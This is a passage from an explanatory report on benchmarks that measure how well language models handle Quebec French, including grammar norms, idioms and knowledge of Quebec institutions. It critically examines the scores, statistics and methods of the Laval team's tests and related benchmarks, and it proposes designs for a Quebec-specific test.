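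A model that "beats" humans on QFrBLiMP therefore agrees with the answer key more often than the students' majority answer did. This is useful in official letters, but a perfect score could even mean that the model sounds stiff in casual conversation. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that anglicisms are partly a matter of style, and that the preference for a French word depends on context and changes over time.

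According to Elchacar (2022), anglicisms were an important target of a broad nineteenth-century campaign to correct the language of French Canadians and bring it into line with that of France. The OQLF still features them prominently in its guide. In QFrCoLA, they account for 3,917 sentences, about 16% of the total. This share reflects how much the OQLF writes about anglicisms, not how often people in Quebec use them.

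Beauchemin and colleagues warn that contamination is also possible, because the guide is a public website and may be in a model's training data. Two facts reduce this concern but do not remove it. The guide prints the rejected wording next to the recommended one, so a model that had memorised the page would have seen both. The BabyLM model also reached 86% after training on Wikipedia, recorded speech to children and other accessible text, and its list of sources does not include the guide, so a high total is possible without contamination. To rule out contamination for a particular model, researchers could write new sentences that follow the same rules and check whether its score holds.

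### Comparing the result with standard French

As a standard French counterpart, the Laval team chose the French part of MultiBLiMP, a set of 255 minimal pairs that they call MultiBLiMP-Fr. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026) automatically generated more than 128,000 minimal pairs on subject-verb agreement in 101 languages for *MultiBLiMP 1.0*.

The two versions of the Laval paper report opposite results. In the preprint, nearly all models scored higher on QFrBLiMP than on MultiBLiMP-Fr. In the version published in March 2026, Beauchemin and colleagues report that most models do significantly worse on Quebec French and only the most capable maintain their performance. Neither result measures the dialect gap properly, because the two benchmarks cover different rules. A model might do worse on QFrBLiMP because the benchmark contains anglicisms and stranded prepositions, and an equally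 difficult test written in Paris could also lower its score.

A fair comparison would test the same phenomena and vary only the norm. *SyntaxGym for French* (2026) now provides better material for the standard side, with hand-checked French minimal pairs covering several constructions. To test anglicisms, researchers would still need pairs on which Quebec and France disagree, such as *courriel* and *e-mail*, with one answer key for Quebec and another for France.

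All 77 models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are much older. The most recent published score on QFrBLiMP is the BabyLM model's 86.0%, and that model was built for research on learning from little text. No score has been published for the leading commercial models of late 2026, and outsiders could not test most of them with perplexity. Outsiders could instead show such a model both sentences and ask which is better written, as the Laval team did with its students. That would test whether the model can recognise the official norm when asked, whereas perplexity tests whether it assigns the official wording a higher probability.

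## Do models understand Quebec expressions?

The Laval researchers, again working independently of Cohere and Mila, built separate tests of whether models know words and phrases particular to Quebec, which QFrBLiMP does little to measure. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, first released in October 2025 and later published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, Beauchemin and colleagues asked 111 language models to choose the correct definition of an expression from ten options. About 65.8% of the models did significantly better on expressions from France than on those from Quebec, while 9.0% did significantly better on the Quebec expressions.

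### How the team built the tests

QFrCoRE contains 4,633 multi-word Quebec expressions, including *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*. Its main source is a printed dictionary of Quebec expressions, which the team scanned and converted to text. The rest come from a dictionary of proverbs and a website. QFrCoRT contains 171 single words, such as *tiguidou*, which means something went extremely well. The team collected these from online glossaries, several written for tourists and newcomers, and removed the anglicisms. For comparison, MFrCoE contains 4,938 expressions in Metropolitan French, from the book *Les 1001 expressions préférées des Français* and a related website, Expressio.

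The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write nine wrong definitions for each item. They gave the model the expression and its true meaning, and asked for another definition that was believable but wrong. A program then scored how closely each wrong definition resembled the true one, using a weighted average of three standard measures of text similarity, and rejected anything above 45%. For an expression that means "to be furious", the program rejected "to be seized with great anger or fury", at 45.6%, and accepted a definition about cooking boar meat, at 35.7%. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, wrote the replacements, with a setting that made its output more varied at each new attempt. Finally, the researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

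This filter prevents a question from having two right answers, but it also removes the wrong answers that would have tested fine distinctions. A model that only associates an expression with anger can pick "to be furious" if no other option mentions a strong emotion.

The French prompt specified whether the expression came from Quebec or from France, and required only the number of the correct definition, counting from zero. The correct definition appeared at a random position in the list. Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, found that each of the ten positions in QFrCoRE holds the right answer between 9.0% and 10.7% of the time. A model therefore gains almost nothing by favouring one position, and random guessing would score 10% on average.

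### What Cohere's models scored

The table gives the accuracy that Beauchemin and colleagues reported for Cohere's models and, for comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which scored highest on Quebec expressions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Parameters | Quebec words | Quebec expressions | Metropolitan expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A (March 2025) | 111 billion | 92.4% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
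| Command R+ (August 2024) | 104 billion | 67.8% | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| Command R (August 2024) | 32 billion | 15.2% | 14.7% | 35.6% |
| Command R7B (December 2024) | 8 billion | 40.4% | 41.3% | 69.9% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 billion | 74.9% | 53.9% | 81.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 8 billion | 54.4% | 34.1% | 67.3% |
| Aya 23 8B | 8 billion | 12.9% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | undisclosed | 99.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

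Command A did far better than Cohere's earlier models. Of the 27 models that exceeded 80% on both Quebec tests, it was one of only four that the results table marks as open-source. Proprietary models averaged 83% on Quebec expressions, compared with 35% for open models, even after the team left out the open models in its lowest-scoring group. The team also listed Command A Reasoning, from August 2025, among its models, but the results table has no score for it.

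Model size explains only part of the variation in scores. The seven models with 32 billion parameters scored between 4.0% and 53.9% on Quebec expressions, and Aya Expanse scored highest. Command R7B beat Command R, which is four times its size, by almost 27 points. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training data, and suspect that the large proprietary models learned from more Quebec websites, novels and news. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the companies do not publish their training data.

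### How the team tested for a gap

To decide whether a model did significantly better on one set than on the other, the team used a two-proportion z-test. This compares the difference between two accuracies with the difference that luck in the selection of questions would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies on Metropolitan and Quebec expressions, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the accuracy on both sets combined. Command A got about 4,733 of the 4,938 Metropolitan expressions and 3,824 of the 4,633 Quebec ones right, so p is 8,557 ÷ 9,571, or 0.894. The square root is 0.0063. Dividing the difference in accuracy, 0.133, by this gives a z of about 21.

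The team set a threshold of 3.29. If a model were equally accurate on both kinds of expression, chance would produce a value above 3.29 or below -3.29 only once in a thousand tests, so chance is very unlikely to explain Command A's gap.

With sets this large, even small differences are statistically significant. A model that gets about half the questions right needs a gap of only 3.4 percentage points to pass the threshold, and one that gets about 97% right needs 1.2. Claude Opus 4.1, with a gap of 3.6 points, has a z-score of about 11. So the 65.8% of models that did significantly better on Metropolitan expressions include some with a gap of a few points and others with one of thirty.

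The gap between Quebec and Metropolitan expressions is much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1 than for Command A in percentage points, but not as a ratio of error rates. Command A got 17.5% of the Quebec expressions wrong, about four times its 4.2% error rate on the Metropolitan ones. Claude Opus 4.1 got 4.6% of the Quebec expressions wrong, nearly five times its 1.0% error rate on the Metropolitan ones.

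### Are the two sets equally hard?

The z-test cannot show why a model did worse on the Quebec expressions. The model may have less knowledge of Quebec, or the Quebec set may contain rarer expressions that would be harder for anyone. Idiom tests can vary widely in difficulty even within one language. Beauchemin and colleagues cite two English tests of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, which got 60% of the idioms right in one and 89% in the other. People got 92% and 100% right.

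The sources give some reason to suspect that the Quebec set is harder. A dictionary of Quebec expressions is likely to record rare and dated phrases as well as common ones, whereas the French book, judging by its title, collects favourites. But that book's 1,001 expressions make up at most about a fifth of MFrCoE. Most of the rest presumably came from the website, which may also have many obscure entries.

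The scores on the 171 Quebec words are more informative. Command A got 92.4% of them right, ten points more than on the Quebec expressions. Applying the team's z-test to Command A's scores on the Quebec words and the Metropolitan expressions gives a z of only 2.2, below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.1 missed only one word and did slightly better on the set than on the Metropolitan expressions. Single words and whole phrases are not strictly comparable, and 171 words are too few to detect a modest gap. Still, these glossaries list what a visitor to Quebec is likely to hear, and the best models had little trouble with it.

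Beauchemin and colleagues considered the two Quebec tests equally difficult because a model's scores on them differed by only 5.5 points on average. But dozens of the models scored close to 10% on both tests, which lowers the average difference without showing anything about difficulty. Among the Cohere models that scored well above chance, Command R7B did about equally well on both tests, but the other four scored between 10 and 23 points higher on the word test.

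In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, researchers further trained nine models on forum posts and other informal text from Quebec. Scores on Metropolitan expressions rose in all nine models, but scores on Quebec expressions fell in eight. The two sets appear to measure different knowledge, because the scores should have moved together if the Quebec set were only a harder version of the same test. Still, it is odd that training on everyday Quebec French should make a model worse at Quebec expressions. In one of the nine models, most of the improvement on QFrCoRE depended on literary works, which date from 1800 to 1960 according to Khan and colleagues. QFrCoRE may therefore reflect the vocabulary of older books more than that of present-day conversation.

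Contamination could also widen the gap. Expressio publishes its expressions and definitions on the web, while the main Quebec source is a printed dictionary. A model is probably more likely to have learned from the website, which would raise its Metropolitan score more than its Quebec score.

The team has not yet collected human scores but plans to, and these would largely show whether Command A's 13-point gap reflects a weakness in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that people in Quebec scored 85% on QFrCoRE and people in France scored 98% on MFrCoE. The human gap would then match Command A's, and it would be hard to attribute the gap to the model. If both groups scored 98%, the model would account for the whole gap. Giving each group both sets would help, because many people in Quebec also know expressions from France.

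The direction of the gap is credible, since almost every capable model has it and the training data gives good reason to expect it. Its size is much less certain, because part of Command A's 13-point gap probably comes from how the team chose the expressions.

### Why did some models score below chance?

Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that over 40% of the models did worse than random guessing on Quebec idioms, and that training on Metropolitan French misled them. The results do not support either claim well.

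About a quarter of the entries in the results table (28) are below the 9.93% that a random program scored on Quebec expressions. Twenty of the 28 are within the range that guessing would produce on a test of this length, roughly 8.5% to 11.5%, so they were no worse than random. The team also counts 40 models that fell below the random program on at least one of the two Quebec tests. But the program was lucky on the test of 171 words and scored 12.3%, so a model that guessed and got the expected 10% on that test would count as worse than random.

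The other eight models really are below chance on Quebec expressions, and seven of them are also below chance on Metropolitan ones. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for example, scored 2.2% on Quebec expressions and 0.4% on Metropolitan expressions. Training on Metropolitan French could lead a model to apply the wrong variety of French, as in the *dépanneur* example, and take Quebec expressions literally, but it can hardly explain below-chance scores on expressions from France.

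A more likely explanation is that these models did not answer in the required form. If a model writes a sentence where the scoring program requires a number, the program may count it as wrong. A model that numbers the options from one instead of zero would also give the wrong number each time it picked the right option. This seems to have happened with Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, or something like it. The results table has two entries for what appears to be the same model, one with 34.1% on Quebec expressions and 67.3% on Metropolitan ones, and the other with 9.4% and exactly 0%. Random guessing would practically never get all 4,938 questions wrong, so the zero must reflect a problem with the answers or the scoring.

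The scoring method can greatly change a model's result. CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, had an accuracy of 10.6% when the Laval team asked it to answer with a number. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* instead treated the definition to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. The same model then scored 27.5% on macro-F1, which averages performance over the ten answer positions. Guessing scores about 10% on either measure, so the model knew something about Quebec expressions that the first method did not detect.

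Macro-F1 also reveals repetitive answers that accuracy hides. A program that always picks the same position gets about 10% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 1.8%. Khan and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 1.8% for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.9% for a chat version of CroissantLLM. These low scores suggest that the models kept picking the same position, or one of a few, whatever the expression.

The same problem affects some of the paper's other findings. Of the ten models that did significantly better on Quebec expressions, nine scored below 20% on both sets. The exception is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that reasons at length before it answers, which scored 64.2% on Quebec expressions and 55.7% on Metropolitan ones. The ordinary version scored 75.7% and 91.9%. The reasoning version more likely did worse on Metropolitan expressions because it often failed to give a readable number than because it understood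 them less well.

Lucie, the model built for French, got 10.1% of the Quebec expressions right and 11.1% of the Metropolitan ones. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the poor results of French-specialised models to the dialect gap, but Lucie was guessing on both sets. Chocolatine 2, another French-specialised model, fits their account better, with 11.3% on the Quebec expressions and 72.1% on the Metropolitan ones. But this 61-point gap is so much larger than any other that someone should check the model's answers before drawing a conclusion from the gap.

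These doubts mainly concern models at the bottom of the table. Command A, Claude and the other models that scored above 80% clearly handled the format. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret, because they may understate a model's knowledge. Command R's score of 14.7% would be worth checking, because it is well below that of a smaller model in the same family.

### Did the AI-written answers make the test easier?

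Humans wrote the true definitions and two OpenAI models wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. Beauchemin and colleagues warn that a model could pick the right answer because it is the only one that does not read like AI text, and that OpenAI's models might be especially good at this.

The scores show no obvious advantage for OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote most of the wrong definitions, got 73.9% of the Quebec expressions right, and GPT-5.1 got 90.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.7%, and three versions of Claude scored above 93%. But a comparison between companies would not reveal whether differences in style helped all models equally.

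The paper does not report testing models on the ten definitions without the expression. In such a test, any accuracy clearly above 10% would come from the wording of the options. Because the team wrote the wrong answers for both sets in the same way, clues in the wording would probably raise both scores and distort the gap between them less than the scores themselves.

### What about COLE and the models of 2026?

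QFrCoRE and QFrCoRT are also part of *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark that combines 23 tests of French, including all four Quebec tests from Laval. *COLE* evaluated 95 models and described regional French as "a major blind spot", with most open models scoring close to chance. It presented Claude Opus 4, at 93.5% on Quebec expressions, as a significant outlier. That description is out of date, since more than two dozen of the 111 models in the later results exceeded 80% on both QFrCoRE and QFrCoRT.

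COLE's overall ranking is a poor guide for anyone choosing a model for Quebec. The composite score is an average of the 23 tests, so a drop of 13 points on Quebec expressions lowers it by only 0.6 points. GPT-5 mini came first with 70.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 with 67.1%, but got only 77.4% of the Quebec expressions right. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge that the composite can hide differences between varieties of French, and suggest a separate score for each. The ranking includes two Cohere models, but not Command A. Aya Expanse 8B scored 37.9%, and Aya 23 scored 30.7%, just below the 31.2% from random answers.

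According to COLE's website, the answer key is hidden, and anyone can have a newer model scored by submitting its answers. Hiding the key discourages cheating, but it does not remove contamination from the dictionaries and websites that the questions draw on. Beauchemin and colleagues also plan a private test set.

The papers published so far contain no scores on Quebec expressions for models released in 2026. The newest models in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* are GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025. The best proprietary models scored above 90% in 2025, so *Lost in Translation* (2026), which also presents COLE, is too sweeping about them when it reports a "catastrophic failure" in understanding regional French. The nine models in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* came out in 2024 or earlier, although that study appeared in November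 2026.

For Cohere, the most important omission is Command A+, which Cohere (2026) released on 20 May 2026, a week before it announced the plans with Mila. The model supports 48 languages, more than twice as many as its predecessors, and Cohere lists French among them as a single language. Command A+ can reasonably be expected to beat Command A's 82.5%, though newer models do not always improve on every test. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on Metropolitan expressions, 99.1%, but its 80.7% on Quebec expressions was ten points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. This comparison needs care because the team may have tested Gemini 3 Pro on a different version of the Quebec word list. Its 85.07% on Quebec words does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 171, but it equals 171 out of 201, and COLE lists QFrCoRT with 201 words.

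Testing Command A+ would not be difficult. Its licence allows anyone to download it, and it can run on one or two high-end graphics processors. Updating the whole table should not be very expensive either, since the Laval team spent nearly US$2,500 to run all the proprietary models on all its tasks.

### What remains for a new test to measure

The best models of 2025 had little room for improvement on QFrCoRE. Claude Opus 4.1 missed about 214 of the 4,633 Quebec expressions. Some of those misses may come from errors in the test, since the team converted scanned pages to text and had AI write more than 40,000 wrong definitions as answer choices. If only 2% of the questions had a faulty key or a second defensible answer, that would be 93 questions, equal to a large share of the model's misses. Differences of a point or two among the leading models would then be impossible to interpret.

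The test still distinguishes well among models that an organisation can run on its own machines, which scored anywhere from chance to a little over 80%. Cohere and Mila can already use QFrCoRE to judge roughly which compact model understands Quebec expressions, provided they check that the models answer in the right format.

The obvious next step for stronger models is to remove the ten options. Choosing a definition from a list is easier than supplying one, because a model can rule out options that do not fit. If Command A guessed at random among all ten options whenever it did not know an expression, its score of 82.5% would mean that it knew about 81% of the expressions. If it could always narrow the unfamiliar ones down to two options and then guessed, it would need to know only 65%. An open question such as "What does this expression mean?" would show which estimate is closer, though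 marking the answers would take more work.

Another approach is to put the expression in a conversation. The Laval tests present each expression alone and state that it comes from Quebec, whereas a customer using a chat window would include it in a longer message without saying where it comes from. The model would first have to notice that the phrase is not literal. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) describes a test of Moroccan Arabic with questions about expressions both on their own and in context. A Quebec version could include expressions that people use ironically, or that mean different things in different regions of the province. It could also draw on recent speech instead of dictionaries, which would reduce the risk of contamination and show whether models understand how people in Quebec talk now.

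A model could score perfectly on definitions without knowing when to use an expression. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of *lâcher son fou* (to let loose and have fun), which suits a Friday night with friends but would be out of place in a formal business meeting. The same is true of the *sacres*. Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Understanding*, test understanding and appropriate use of figurative expressions separately. Testing appropriate use in Quebec French would require people or other models to judge what models write.

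## How can a model's knowledge of Quebec and its institutions be tested?

A model could understand every expression in the Laval tests and still not know which public body settles rent disputes in Quebec. Testing for that knowledge requires questions about Quebec itself. Translating an English test is the cheapest way to get one in French, but it yields almost no such questions.

### Why a translated test misses local knowledge

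Developers often measure general knowledge with MMLU, an English test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and translate it to compare languages. Some of its subjects, such as US history and US law, are still about the United States when translated into French. The instructions for one subject call for a judgement by "moral standards in the US". Doing well on these questions in French shows that a model can read French and knows about the United States, but not that it knows about Quebec.

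For Global MMLU, Singh and colleagues at Cohere's research lab and partner institutions measured how common such questions are. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, which 200 paid and volunteer annotators reviewed in English. At least three people read each question and marked whether the answer required knowledge of a particular culture, a particular region or an English dialect. A label counted if at least half of that question's reviewers chose it. By this measure, 792 questions, or 28%, were culturally sensitive.

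Annotators tagged 86.5% of the cultural questions as Western, and nearly three-quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. North America accounts for 64.5% of the regional questions, but few of those are probably about Canada, because the test is so heavily American.

The choice of questions also affected how the models ranked. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample and then on each part of it. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the questions that needed no cultural knowledge, by 3.7 places in total, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the culturally sensitive ones. In French, Cohere's Command R and Aya Expanse 32B each rose two places on the sensitive questions, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell three.

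Culture may not explain all of this movement. Humanities subjects account for 56% of the sensitive questions but only 10% of the others, and 45% of the others are about science, technology or mathematics. A model that is weak at mathematics would therefore tend to rise on the sensitive questions, whatever it knows about any culture. The gain for Cohere's models also does not show that they know French-speaking societies well, because so many of the sensitive questions are about the United States.

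Professional annotators corrected the French version of Global MMLU. This removes awkward wording but cannot change what the questions are about. Singh and colleagues also state that they did not address dialects. A translated test can still help rule out generally poor French as the reason for a low score on Quebec questions.

### Questions from local exams

Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, avoided translation by collecting questions already written for local use. Native speakers helped them gather 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. The sources include school and university exams, professional certifications and driving tests. They classed about two-thirds of the questions as depending, or possibly depending, on the region, for example because the answer involves local law or history. But they labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so some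 labels will be wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, answered about 77% of a sample of questions correctly. It scored 80.7% in French overall, but 68.1% on the French-language licence exams. The lower score could reflect missing local knowledge, or licence exams may be harder for models than other subjects. History allows a fairer comparison, because schools teach both their own region's history and the world's. GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. Quebec's secondary schools also teach both, so researchers could repeat the comparison there.

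INCLUDE has 2,457 questions in French and reports its results by language, so its French score does not show how well a model knows Quebec. Romanou and colleagues recorded each exam's country, so others could check whether any of the French exams come from Canada.

*Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025) extended the approach to images. Most contributors belonged to the volunteer community around Cohere's research lab, and one co-author was at Mila. They collected 20,911 exam questions in 18 languages, and 55% of the questions require an image. The 762 French questions all cover a single subject, so they cannot measure broad knowledge of any French-speaking society.

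One of their checks was to remove the images from questions meant to require them. The accuracy of a small Qwen model fell only from 36.9% to 33.4%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept most of its lead over guessing without seeing the images. A Quebec test that used photos of parking signs or government forms would need the same check, or it might measure how well a model can guess the answers from the text.

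### What Mila's researchers have tested

In 2024, well before the May 2026 announcement, researchers at Mila introduced CulturalVQA, which tests models' cultural knowledge with questions about images. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Nayak, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the test's 2,378 questions and 7,206 answers, which annotators wrote about images from 11 countries. Models at the time did much better on North American cultures than on African-Islamic ones, and better on clothing and rituals than on food and drink. GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 43% to 72% depending on the country, according to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025).

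The North American result is a poor measure of what a model knows about Quebec. A model could know a great deal about Thanksgiving in the United States and nothing about Quebec sugar shacks, and a single score for the whole continent would not show the difference.

Two later studies listed on a researcher's page at Mila look at "unlearning", which means making a trained model forget something, such as a stereotype. In one, the researchers removed stereotypes in English, French or Hindi and checked whether this affected the other languages. In the other, they translated tests of stereotypes and factual knowledge into ten languages, including French, and ran them on Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B. Translation suits this work because the researchers need the same content in every language, but the translated questions are no more specific to Quebec than those in Global MMLU.

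Mila therefore has experience with both methods. For the Quebec project, the handwritten questions of CulturalVQA are the more relevant precedent.

### How CARTE tests knowledge of France

The closest existing model for a Quebec test is *CARTE*, because it is in French and covers knowledge below the national level. A team based mainly at École Polytechnique, near Paris, built its 3,132 questions in four steps:

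1. People selected French documents from the open collections of public institutions and checked their quality. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 4,354 questions from them.
2. Two volunteers reviewed 1,092 of the questions, about a quarter. They judged 88.8% correct, 7.2% incorrect and 3.9% uncertain.
3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 screened the rest, with the volunteers' verdicts and comments as a guide. It reworded some questions and rated how specific each one was to its region. This left 3,173 questions.
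4. The team ran 32 open models on these questions. Volunteers re-examined the 190 that fewer than 10% of the models got right, and removed 41 of them.

People chose the sources and checked part of the result, but an AI model wrote the questions. The second human check covered only questions that nearly all the models got wrong. If Gemini wrote a wrong answer into the key because of a common misconception, other models might well give the same answer, and the question would look easy. Only the first review or Claude's screening could have caught such an error.

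Each question has five options, including "I don't know", which counts as wrong. Random guessing scores 20%, or 25% if the guesser never picks "I don't know". The team tested 35 models, three of them commercial. The other 32 are open models with between 1 and 30 billion parameters.

The table gives the scores of two open models on the twelve topics. Of the 32 models, Luciole 23B, a French model, scored highest, and Aya Expanse 8B is the only one from Cohere. The team gave the models no worked examples beforehand.

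| Topic | Questions | Luciole 23B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and governance | 214 | 86.4% | 77.1% |
| Society | 155 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Culture and traditions | 544 | 79.6% | 67.1% |
| Language | 277 | 78.7% | 70.0% |
| Environment and biodiversity | 271 | 77.9% | 64.6% |
| Territory and planning | 107 | 77.6% | 53.3% |
| Infrastructure and networks | 167 | 77.2% | 70.1% |
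| Agriculture and local produce | 173 | 76.3% | 56.1% |
| History and heritage | 604 | 70.5% | 57.0% |
| Economy and industry | 358 | 70.4% | 65.4% |
| Transport and mobility | 58 | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| Demography | 204 | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| All topics | 3,132 | 75.6% | 64.0% |

The commercial models did much better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 95%, and two GLM models from China scored between 85% and 87%. The team cautions that Gemini may have benefited from familiar phrasing, because an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions. Even so, the GLM results suggest that a Quebec test of similar difficulty might leave the strongest models little room for improvement.

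The models' scores varied by region of France. Luciole scored 88.7% on questions about the country as a whole and 81.2% on the Paris region, but 65.0% on Centre-Val de Loire, a region south-west of Paris. Aya Expanse scored 74.5%, 70.7% and 56.2%, respectively. The team attributes the differences to how much text about each region was in the models' training data, because the regions ranked in a similar order for French, European and general multilingual models.

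The 16-point gap in Luciole's accuracy between Centre-Val de Loire and the Paris region is probably mostly real, though harder questions may explain some of it. Demography, Luciole's worst topic, makes up 15% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire but only 5% of those on the Paris region. If Luciole had matched its overall accuracy on each topic in both regions, the difference in topics would have produced a gap of about three points. Questions within a topic may also differ in difficulty, which this estimate doesn't account for.

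### What would carry over to Quebec?

Most of the twelve topics would suit Quebec with small changes. So would the rule Claude applied when rating the questions, which was to imagine replacing the region with another and see whether the answer stayed the same. Writers could try replacing Quebec with France and then with Ontario. A question with the same answer in France can't show whether a model defaults to France, and one with the same answer in Ontario tests knowledge of Canada rather than of Quebec.

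The "I don't know" option would be useful too, especially if researchers reported those answers separately. *CARTE* scores both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, but someone who asks which office to contact is better off hearing "I don't know" than the name of the wrong office. Lucie, an older French model, chose "I don't know" for 18% of the questions, while Aya Expanse chose it for under 1%.

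The scores would not carry over to Quebec. Institutions were the easiest topic for both models in the table, probably because French institutions appear so often in text from France. Quebec's institutions could be among the hardest topics, because the model has learned from that same text to give the answer that is correct for France.

The wrong options would also have to change. *CARTE* often takes them from other regions of France or Europe. A Quebec test should usually include the equivalent body in France, and often the federal or Ontario one. Some questions can also have more than one right answer because Quebec is part of a federation. For example, people in Quebec file income tax returns with both the provincial and federal governments, so "Where do I send my tax return?" has two right answers.

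*CARTE* covers only the 13 regions of metropolitan France. Its priorities for future versions include the overseas regions and the French-speaking parts of Belgium and Switzerland, but not Quebec. A Quebec test would need its own documents and reviewers who live there. *CARTE*'s two volunteer reviewers could look up anything they were unsure of, but people who have dealt with Quebec's institutions would be more likely to notice when a question is technically right but no longer matches practice.

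### One question asked in two ways

The following example is an illustration, not a method that Cohere and Mila have announced. A tenant asks in French where to contest a rent increase. In Quebec, the answer is the Tribunal administratif du logement, the province's housing tribunal. A researcher asks the question once with Quebec named and once with only local cues:

- *J'habite au Québec et mon propriétaire augmente mon loyer. Où puis-je contester la hausse?* ("I live in Quebec and my landlord is raising my rent. Where can I contest the increase?")
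- *Mon propriétaire augmente le loyer de mon 4½ à partir du 1er juillet. Où puis-je contester la hausse?* ("My landlord is raising the rent on my 4½ from 1 July. Where can I contest the increase?")

The second version has two cues that the setting is Quebec. Quebecers describe a flat by its number of rooms, counting the bathroom as a half, and many Quebec leases begin on 1 July. A person from Montreal would recognise the setting at once, but a model that defaults to France might recommend the *commission départementale de conciliation*, which deals with rent disputes in France.

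The researcher would need many questions, on subjects such as health cards, driving licences and school enrolment. Suppose two models answer 100 such questions in both versions, with these invented results:

| | Quebec named | Local cues only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Model B | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

With local cues only, the models look equally good. But model A has learned most of the answers and often fails to apply them, while model B can't give 38% of them even when it is told where the user lives. A company could largely fix model A by telling it that its users are in Quebec, or by having it prompt them for their location. Model B would need more training on Quebec or access to a search tool.

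Because both versions of a question have the same answer, the researcher can also check whether the difference could be luck. Suppose model A answered 32 questions correctly only when they named Quebec, and 2 only when they used local cues. If naming Quebec made no difference, these 34 questions should split roughly evenly, and a split of 32 to 2 would be extremely unlikely.

To tell whether the 30-point drop reflects a default to France, the researcher would have to read the wrong answers and count how many would be right in France. If many of them name an Ontario body, the model has recognised Canada but not Quebec. The model may also have failed to understand "4½", which the researcher could check by asking it where the writer probably lives. If the model asks for the user's location, that is a sensible response and should not count as an error.

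Romanou and colleagues tried something similar when they added an instruction to consider the region of each question. The instruction seldom improved the scores, probably because the language already indicated the region. A question in Greek, for example, is almost certainly about Greece. People speak French in many countries, so it is a much weaker clue, and naming Quebec could make a larger difference.

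In the second version, the model should answer in its own words, because a Quebec tribunal among multiple-choice options would be a clue to where the tenant lives. Grading these answers is manageable when the grader only has to look for a name. The answer key also needs a date, because the tribunal was called the Régie du logement until 2020 and a model trained on older text may still use that name. The researcher should count that answer separately, since it is outdated but far more useful to a tenant than the name of a French commission.

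### Is a list of facts enough?

Some researchers object that culture is more than a list of facts. In *VULCA-Bench*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of models that handle images mostly check whether a model can recognise objects, describe scenes and answer factual questions. They paired 7,410 artworks with critiques by experts from eight cultural traditions, and divided understanding into five levels, from seeing what is in the picture to grasping the philosophy behind it. In pilot tests, models did worse on the three upper levels. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* similarly criticises existing tests for leaving out how culture shapes people's thoughts and interactions.

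Both papers are about images, but the objection applies equally to text. A model could send a Quebec tenant to the right tribunal but draft a letter so aggressive that it sours relations with a landlord who lives downstairs. Testing the model on a list of institutions would not reveal that weakness. If the pilot results hold more widely, a score based on facts will also tend to overstate how well a model understands a culture.

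A ministry or bank that wants to put a chatbot in front of the public has good reason to start by testing facts about institutions, because mistakes about them do direct harm and are easy to check. A tenant who writes to a body in France loses time and may miss a deadline in Quebec. Reviewers can find the right answer by looking up the law, whereas Quebecers may reasonably disagree about the tone of a letter. A high score on such a test still doesn't justify advertising a model as one that understands Quebec culture.

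Choosing the facts also takes judgement. The *CARTE* team acknowledges that its sources may favour dominant accounts over those of minorities. A Quebec test drawn only from provincial government documents would probably have few questions about institutions that First Nations and Inuit communities run themselves, so a model could score well without any knowledge of those institutions. The test's designers could avoid this by deciding in advance how many questions to devote to each community and asking members of those communities to write them.

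## How can the answers a model writes for Quebec readers be judged?

A model may pick the right definition of *souper* from a list and still write *dîner* for the evening meal in an invitation, where it has to supply every word itself.

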